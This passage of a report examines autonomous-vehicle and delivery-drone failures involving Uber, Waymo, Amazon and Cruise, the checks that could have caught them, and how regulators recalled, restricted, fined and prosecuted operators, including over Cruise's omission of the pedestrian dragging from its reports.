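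Uber chose to suppress false alarms and rely on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, but the driver was watching a video. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut from two safety drivers per car to one, according to Fortune (2019), and the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The changing labels were a perception failure, but the decision to leave one easily bored person as the last protection was a management failure that mattered as much.

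Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. The company could have discovered the problem beforehand by testing the car with somebody pushing a bicycle across a dark road. KPBS (2019) reported the NTSB's findings that the car did not recognise a jaywalking pedestrian and that Uber had not designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision.

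### Amazon's drones in the rain and at the crane

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell within minutes of each other in light rain at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. NTSB records show that the lidar each drone used to measure its height gave false readings, and that the software then registered a landing and cut power to the propellers. One drone was about 217 feet (66 metres) up and the other about 183 feet (56 metres).

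A recent software change had made the lidar readings more vulnerable to rain. Amazon's previous model had switches underneath that closed when the drone touched the ground, but the MK30 had none. Those switches would have shown that the lidar was wrong. Comparing the lidar readings with the satellite position or air pressure might also have revealed the error, since both would have shown that the drone was well above the ground.

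Nobody was hurt, and a test site is the right place to discover such a fault. As in the school bus case, a change to one part of the software exposed a weakness elsewhere. This error left less room for recovery, though, because a drone that wrongly registers that it has landed will fall.

In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Cranes move between sites, so an accurate map of tall structures can become dangerously wrong within a day. Amazon said afterwards that it had added visual inspections of the landscape to look for cranes and similar obstructions. These should help with cranes that are up during an inspection, but they leave a gap of a few hours in which only the drone's own sensors can detect a new one.

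### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires. The company said its cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

As an extra precaution, cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that a signal was out before they crossed. Such requests are rare on an ordinary day. With so many lights out at once, they arrived faster than staff could answer, so cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next day.

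A small model shows how quickly this can happen. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose 500 cars are driving in the affected area, each reaches a dark signal every five minutes, and one time in five it asks for help. That makes 20 requests a minute. If an answer takes 30 seconds, five staff can handle ten a minute, so the queue grows. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue eventually levels off, but only when:

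(500 − Q) / 25 = 10

Here *Q* is the number of cars waiting, and each moving car sends a request every 25 minutes on average. Solving for *Q* gives 250, so half the fleet would be stopped at junctions. Ten staff could have kept up with the requests. For comparison, Waymo's cars across California made about 1.2 remote-assistance stops a minute on average in the third quarter of 2026.

Every car in this example behaves cautiously and follows its instructions. The failure appears only when many cars do so together, so single-car tests cannot reveal it. Three months later, a loss of contact stranded Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan. The cause was different, but the weakness was the same: a whole fleet depended on one distant service.

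Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That removes some of the questions, but a flood or earthquake would bring others.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, which could lead to a loss of control.

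This failure differed from the one in Tempe because the car's sensors had worked and the fault was in how the car responded. The fault doesn't seem to have come from a recent update, since the recall covers software going back to March 2022. Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without this weakness leading to a recall, which is less surprising given how rarely fast roads in Phoenix or Los Angeles are covered in deep water.

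Waymo restricted its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. When it filed the report in May, it was still working on the software. Narrowing the operating limits was a quick and legitimate repair, but it relies on knowing in advance where and when a road will flood.

Closed freeway lanes remained a problem for Waymo after its June recall over construction zones. The company put cars back on freeways at the end of July. On 17 November, California ordered them off again, calling their driving there an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A new recall covered 4,488 cars after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and Waymo did not yet have a final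 fix (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

It isn't yet publicly known whether the November entries had the same cause as the earlier ones. But as with the school buses, the company corrected the fault it had found, and its cars kept making what looked from outside like the same mistake. Roadwork layouts are unusually hard to list in advance, because crews place cones differently every night and a closed lane may be marked by a lorry, a sign, a flare or a person with a torch.

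### Which checks could have caught these faults

Six mechanisms account for most of these cases, and several cases involve more than one.

| Mechanism | Example | Check that could have caught it | Check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Staying still for a bus or clearing its way | Ranked rules, tested in scenarios that last until the bus leaves | Testing each feature separately |
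| Side effect of an update | New prediction software; Amazon's lidar change | Running old recordings through the new version | Miles driven by earlier versions |
| Misperception | Herzberg's changing labels; rain read as ground | Unusual objects and bad weather on a track; comparing sensors | Proof that the decision rules are correct |
| Situation nobody listed | A new crane; deep water on a fast road | Close review of the first odd event in service | Any fixed list of scenarios |
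| Human helper's error | "No" on East Oltorf Street | Testing staff on recorded scenes | Simulation in which helpers are always right |
| Fault shared by a fleet | Dark traffic lights; drones falling in pairs | Drills that overload the whole service | Single-vehicle tests, however many |

#### Conflicts and updates

The school bus fault was easier to catch before release than most. Waymo's vehicles had encountered many school buses by August 2025, and replaying those recordings would have let the company compare the new release with the old at each one. Replays can mislead when other drivers would have reacted to the new software, but that doesn't matter here because moving off while the bus's stop arm is still out is wrong whatever other drivers do.

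But the recording has to continue after the car first slows or stops. In the faulty cases covered by the recall, the car slowed or stopped and then drove past the bus. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a pass. NHTSA's December letter distinguishes between a bus that is preparing to load, loading and finishing, and treats driving past at any time while the arm is out as a violation. Each of those stages would make a good test.

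It would also have helped to write the rule "Never pass while the signals are active" as □ (active → ¬pass), which a program can check against every simulated journey. This would not have helped on 12 January if the software accepted the worker's "No" as a fact, because there would then have been no violation in the log, as with a missed stop line.

Ordinary road testing was much less likely to reveal the fault. NHTSA estimated that Waymo drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the broad rollout and the end of the correction. Twelve citations over that distance is one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet that drove 100,000 miles before the release would have had about a 6% chance of receiving even one. The chance was lower still because most American schools are closed in July and early August, when a release dated 20 August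 would be on the road for testing.

Before the recall's details were widely discussed, Koopman argued that either the behaviour was old, and Waymo had to explain why it had not noticed it, or the behaviour was new, and the miles driven before it appeared were weak evidence about the software now on the road. The recall report supports the second possibility for the main fault. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a few weeks before the release that introduced the fault.

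#### Perception and unlisted situations

The best way to catch perception faults is to test the sensors in poor conditions and check their readings against a second source. A team can spray water at a drone's lidar on a test stand in an afternoon. It should repeat the test whenever the lidar software changes, even if the change has nothing to do with rain. Formal proof helps little with these faults, because a program that correctly cuts the motors after landing will also cut them when it mistakenly detects a landing.

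A hazard review might well have listed cranes and flooded roads, which are both obvious in hindsight. But the flood case shows that listing a hazard is not enough. Waymo's software could already detect deep water, so someone had thought of it, but they still had to settle what the car should do about it at 40 mph. A reviewer should ask for the intended response to every listed hazard, then check that response at the highest permitted speed.

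The company has to monitor its vehicles for problems the list leaves out, and this works only if it treats one strange event as a possible pattern. Waymo did this after the flooded road event and changed its operations the same day. The first known school bus event was on 22 September, and Waymo decided to correct the software on 30 October.

#### Helpers and whole fleets

A company can measure how often its remote staff misjudge scenes, as it does with sensors, by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work. Showing that they misjudge fewer than 1 in 1,000 school bus scenes takes about 3,000 answers with no mistakes, by the rule of three. Some scenes should show other drivers doing the wrong thing, as happened on East Oltorf Street.

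Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage a fault can do, but it finds only frequent faults. If Waymo had given the August software to 5% of its cars, they would have driven about 100,000 miles a week. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, the first citation would have taken about 15 weeks on average. Sending those cars past schools at opening and closing times, with safety drivers on board, would have shortened the wait considerably.

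Drone operators can use a cruder protection, which is to automatically hold or divert every drone of the same type after an unexplained crash. In Pendleton, the second aircraft was still flying when the first one fell, and in Tolleson, the second hit the crane minutes after the first. In cases like these, the operator would lose one aircraft instead of two. The order would have to allow for the fault, because telling a drone to land doesn't help if its software can't locate the ground.

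## Stopping, correcting and penalising bad behaviour

The operator can usually act first, because it can halt its own fleet within minutes without anyone's permission. Public bodies first have to learn of the problem, and their slower measures also require proof.

| Response | Who can use it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vehicles away from a scene | Operator; local emergency officials in California; for aircraft, the FAA | Minutes |
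| Restrict hours, areas, speeds or weather | Operator; permit authority | Same day for an operator, days or weeks for an authority |
| Ground the fleet | Operator; for aircraft, the FAA by emergency order | Minutes for an operator, days or weeks for the FAA |
| Recall the software | Manufacturer; NHTSA can order one | Weeks or months, longer if the company fights it |
| Suspend a permit | Permit authority | At once after a decision that may take weeks |
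| Fine | Permit authorities, NHTSA, the FAA | Months to more than a year |
| Sue | Injured people, families, insurers | Often years |
| Prosecute | Public prosecutors | Often a year or more |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) created the fastest of the public powers in April 2026. Its rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let a local emergency official send companies an electronic boundary around a fire or a crime scene. Each company then has two minutes to direct its cars out of the area, and no other cars may enter. It must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. A car boxed in behind a fire engine can't obey an order to leave, and a car that has lost its data link, as Apollo Go's did in Wuhan, won't receive one.

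The same rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather, so it no longer has to choose between doing nothing and suspending the whole service. It used this power to ban Waymo from freeways. The ban took effect on 11 November 2026, six days before the public learned of it. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV said that earlier restrictions and corrections, made after similar incidents on 18 May, had not stopped the problem. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

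Waymo replied that nobody was hurt near the Highway 101 site and that its cars hit nothing there, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The company also stopped driving on freeways in the other states where it had done so, but its cars kept operating on city streets.

A recall doesn't necessarily take any cars off the road. Waymo, for example, filed its school bus recall when every affected car already had the new software. NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses, but it has to investigate first and the company can contest the order in court, so most recalls are formally voluntary.

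### Cruise, 2 October 2023

The best-documented use of the stronger measures followed a crash in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times in the table are measured from the moment the taxi hit a pedestrian.

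| Time | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | A woman steps onto the far crossing against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.8 s | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her, having barely begun to brake | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath | 0 |
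| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver caused the first impact and fled. But Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman adds that the taxi had been accelerating towards a person on a crossing, where California law requires a driver to slow down. Its software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and didn't treat it as a warning when oncoming traffic left her stranded in the next lane.

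The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, Cruise's software made the car either stay put or pull out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. It classified this one as a side impact and, a twentieth of a second after the car stopped, set it to pull over. The car was already moving when remote staff in Arizona connected. The woman's trapped legs made a wheel slip, and the software responded to the slip by slowing the car to a halt, without detecting her. Had the wheel not slipped, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

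#### What Cruise left out

Cruise staff spoke to NHTSA by video call the next morning. Their summary omitted the dragging, and technical problems kept that part of the footage from playing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day, but its written report that afternoon left out the dragging, as did a second report on 11 October. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a written report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

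The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, waited longer for the full video, until 19 October. A Cruise employee had told one of the commission's analysts by phone on 3 October that the car had stopped immediately, and had not mentioned the second movement. On 24 October Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators.

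| Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with no end date |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise | Stopped its whole driverless fleet |
| 7 November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled the software on 950 vehicles |
| 20 June 2024 | Public Utilities Commission | Approved a settlement with a $112,500 penalty |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
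| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Filed a criminal charge and deferred it for three years, with a $500,000 fine |

Public bodies fined Cruise a total of $2.11 million, all of it for what the company reported or failed to report and none for hitting the woman or dragging her.

The authorities all treated the omission as misconduct, but for different reasons. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresenting safety information as one of the grounds for suspension, alongside a finding that the cars were not safe. The California Public Utilities Commission argued in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) that a company can mislead it by leaving out an essential fact, even unintentionally. NHTSA did not accept that sending a video made up for an incomplete written report. Prosecutors went furthest, charging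 Cruise with submitting a false record to influence a federal investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility.

The commission's penalty was $7,500 for each of 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) reported this as the maximum, but it was the maximum only under the section of the law that the commission applied. Its ruling had also listed a section allowing up to $100,000 per offence, which would have come to $1.5 million for 15 offences. Cruise had first offered $75,000.

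NHTSA's order was more useful for the information it required than for its financial penalty. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage by postal district, its software updates, its known traffic violations (including those without a citation), and the safety results that would make it shrink its service. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require any company to report most of this. However, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis less than three months later, so Cruise filed few of these reports.

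### Who answers when there is no driver

Police can leave a parking ticket on an empty car because parking tickets go to the car's owner, but a ticket for a moving violation normally goes to the driver. When a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno, California, in September 2025, the officers had nobody to cite and had to call the company. Texas had already solved this problem by treating the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) as the operator for the purposes of traffic law.

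Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer tells the remote operator, then leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car or gives it to a company representative. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car put someone in danger. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

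The notice carries no fine, and Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* reported that the law sets no specific punishment. The DMV told reporters that it would investigate each notice, decide what the company must fix, and restrict or suspend the permit if the company couldn't fix it, according to The Washington Times (2026). This process suits software better than a fine, since one illegal turn may reveal a fault in every car. But it relies on the company to send the DMV evidence against itself. Police would close that gap by sending the DMV their own copy of each notice. The DMV doesn't appear to have published a count of notices by early December 2026, so outsiders can't judge whether the notices work.

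Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, if a car breaks a traffic law, the government can fine the company responsible for it (the authorised self-driving entity), suspend its authorisation, or require it to correct the fault. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is false or misleading, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to two years. The maximum rises to 14 years when the missing information concerns a danger that leads to death or serious injury. If the Act had applied in San Francisco, a Cruise manager could have risked prison over the paragraph missing from the company's reports.

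People who are hurt can also sue. In an American product liability case, the injured person argues that the vehicle had a defective design or came without a proper warning. Either is hard to prove when the fault is somewhere in a trained network and the company holds the logs. It is easier to argue that the car did something a human driver would be liable for, such as running a red light. In Britain, victims can usually avoid this argument because the insurer of an automated vehicle pays them first and can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer.

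Private claims can cost far more than public penalties. Cruise settled with the injured woman, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver was using its driver-assistance system. That is about 115 times what Cruise paid in public penalties, though Tesla contested the verdict.

### Duties and penalties in the air

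A drone usually has an identifiable person in charge, even when software flies it. Under the FAA's rules for small drones, the remote pilot must inspect the aircraft before flight, keep it from endangering others and land it if it becomes unsafe. A delivery company that holds an air carrier certificate is also responsible for training, maintenance and record-keeping. The draft Part 108 rule would shift some responsibility from the individual to the company.

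The FAA can issue a warning, require training, fine a drone operator up to $75,000 per violation, or suspend or revoke a certificate. An ordinary suspension is usually on hold while the holder appeals to the NTSB. An emergency order takes effect at once, and the NTSB then has 60 days to decide the appeal.

Actual fines have been much smaller than the maximum. The FAA proposed $341,413 in penalties against 27 people for violations between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600 each. The hobbyist whose drone hit the firefighting plane over Los Angeles in January 2025 was prosecuted instead. He pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an uncrewed aircraft and agreed to pay at least $65,000 for repairs and do 150 hours of community service.

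That case was simple because one man flew the drone and lost sight of it. When software causes the failure, operators have tended to act before the FAA does. Amazon stopped its drone deliveries for about two months in early 2025, after the crashes in Pendleton, and resumed them once the FAA approved a change to how the drone measured its height.

### What makes a correction credible

Cruise's recall covered some of what a credible correction needs and left out the rest.

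*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise submitted to NHTSA in 2023, lists the cause only as "NR", for "not reported". Elsewhere on the form, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, but not why. Koopman found part of the reason in Exponent's report: the car's body had hidden much of the woman from its lidar just before the impact. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether the new software dealt with the blind spot or only changed what the car did afterwards.

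To test a fix, the company should run the old software through the scenario to reproduce the fault, then run the new software to show that the fault is gone. If the old software also passes, the test did not trigger the fault, which may be what happened in Waymo's four-hour trial with school buses. Cruise stated that its new software would have kept the car still on 2 October. A good test would also vary the position of the person on the ground and include cases where staying still is wrong, such as after a minor scrape on a railway crossing.

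Cruise released the update in stages, putting it into its supervised test cars first and promising to install it in the driverless ones before they returned. A staged release can reveal new faults that an update introduces, but it can't confirm that the update has fixed a rare one. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate had fallen, even if it started at the higher rate.

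**Independent checks**

Cruise decided for itself that the update worked, as it had after an earlier recall in 2023, when its software wrongly predicted how an articulated vehicle would move. NHTSA had opened an inquiry on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the inquiry 15 months later, citing the later recall and the absence of Cruise cars still driving themselves on public roads (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025)). But that recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision, so NHTSA never ruled on whether the car should have been accelerating towards a woman on a crossing.

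The choice of outside checker also matters. Cruise published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that was unusually frank about the company's failings. But Smith (2024), a law professor who specialises in automated driving, pointed out that the firm represented Cruise and General Motors, and that the report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. NHTSA's renewed inquiry into Waymo and school buses is a better model, because the agency is counting incidents that happened after the fix.

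### How strong the response should be

Critics of weak enforcement can point to San Francisco's parking tickets. Waymo's cars received 589 in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million, or about $120 each. Averaged over all of Waymo's rides in California, the 2026 tickets cost roughly five cents a ride. A company could rationally decide to keep stopping where it is convenient and pay the fines.

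Fines for concealment have to be even larger, because the company may not be caught. If hiding a crash would save a company $20 million in lost business, and it has a one in four chance of being found out, the penalty has to exceed $80 million to make honesty cheaper. In 2015 General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle a case that included hiding an ignition fault from NHTSA. That was 1,800 times Cruise's criminal fine, although the ignition fault had killed many people.

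The suspension hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its staff, and General Motors later gave up on driverless taxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension also came sooner, 22 days after the crash, while the first fine took more than eight months.

However, suspending a safe service can cause injuries. Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers, and its cars drive about 2.6 million miles a week in California. If people drove those miles instead, suspending the fleet would cause about eight more injury crashes a week, or about four using the insurers' benchmark adjusted for unreported crashes. A regulator should weigh those extra crashes before stopping every car over a fault that appears only on freeways. The DMV's November order avoided most of this harm by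 letting the cars keep driving on city streets.

This argument applies only if the regulator can trust the company's figures. After Cruise left the dragging out of its account, the DMV had good reason to doubt the rest of Cruise's safety record, so it couldn't reliably estimate what the public would lose from a suspension. That is a strong reason to punish concealment more severely than the fault itself.

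Companies also argue that harsh penalties discourage open reporting. The Cruise case gives this some support. One of the DMV's grounds for suspending Cruise was that its cars were unsafe, so a complete report on the first morning might have led to a suspension anyway. A company in that position has a motive to say as little as possible. Regulators can weaken that motive by visibly treating honest reports better than omissions they discover. Prosecutors did something similar when they gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal inquiry and making witnesses available, though Cruise took those steps only after its omission had been discovered.

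### How aviation protects people who report errors

A pilot who breaks an FAA rule by mistake can report it confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the account. If the pilot reports within 10 days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover deliberate acts, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

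Airlines and other certificate holders have a similar arrangement with the FAA. The agency will normally send a company a letter instead of a fine if the company discloses an accidental violation before the agency learns of it, stops it at once and makes a lasting fix that the agency accepts. European law also protects aviation staff who report their own mistakes, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful violation.

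None of these schemes would have protected Cruise, which had a legal duty to report a serious accident. They would suit events that driverless taxi companies don't have to disclose, such as close passes and wrong answers from remote staff. The worker in Michigan who answered "No" about the Austin school bus could explain the mistake without fear of dismissal, and other companies could learn whether the question or the video caused it. The protection should end if the company knows about a fault and lets it continue, since otherwise it could report the fault and then keep repeating it without penalty.

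Britain has adopted part of this approach for road vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame. They will have powers to demand evidence, so they won't depend on companies to volunteer it.
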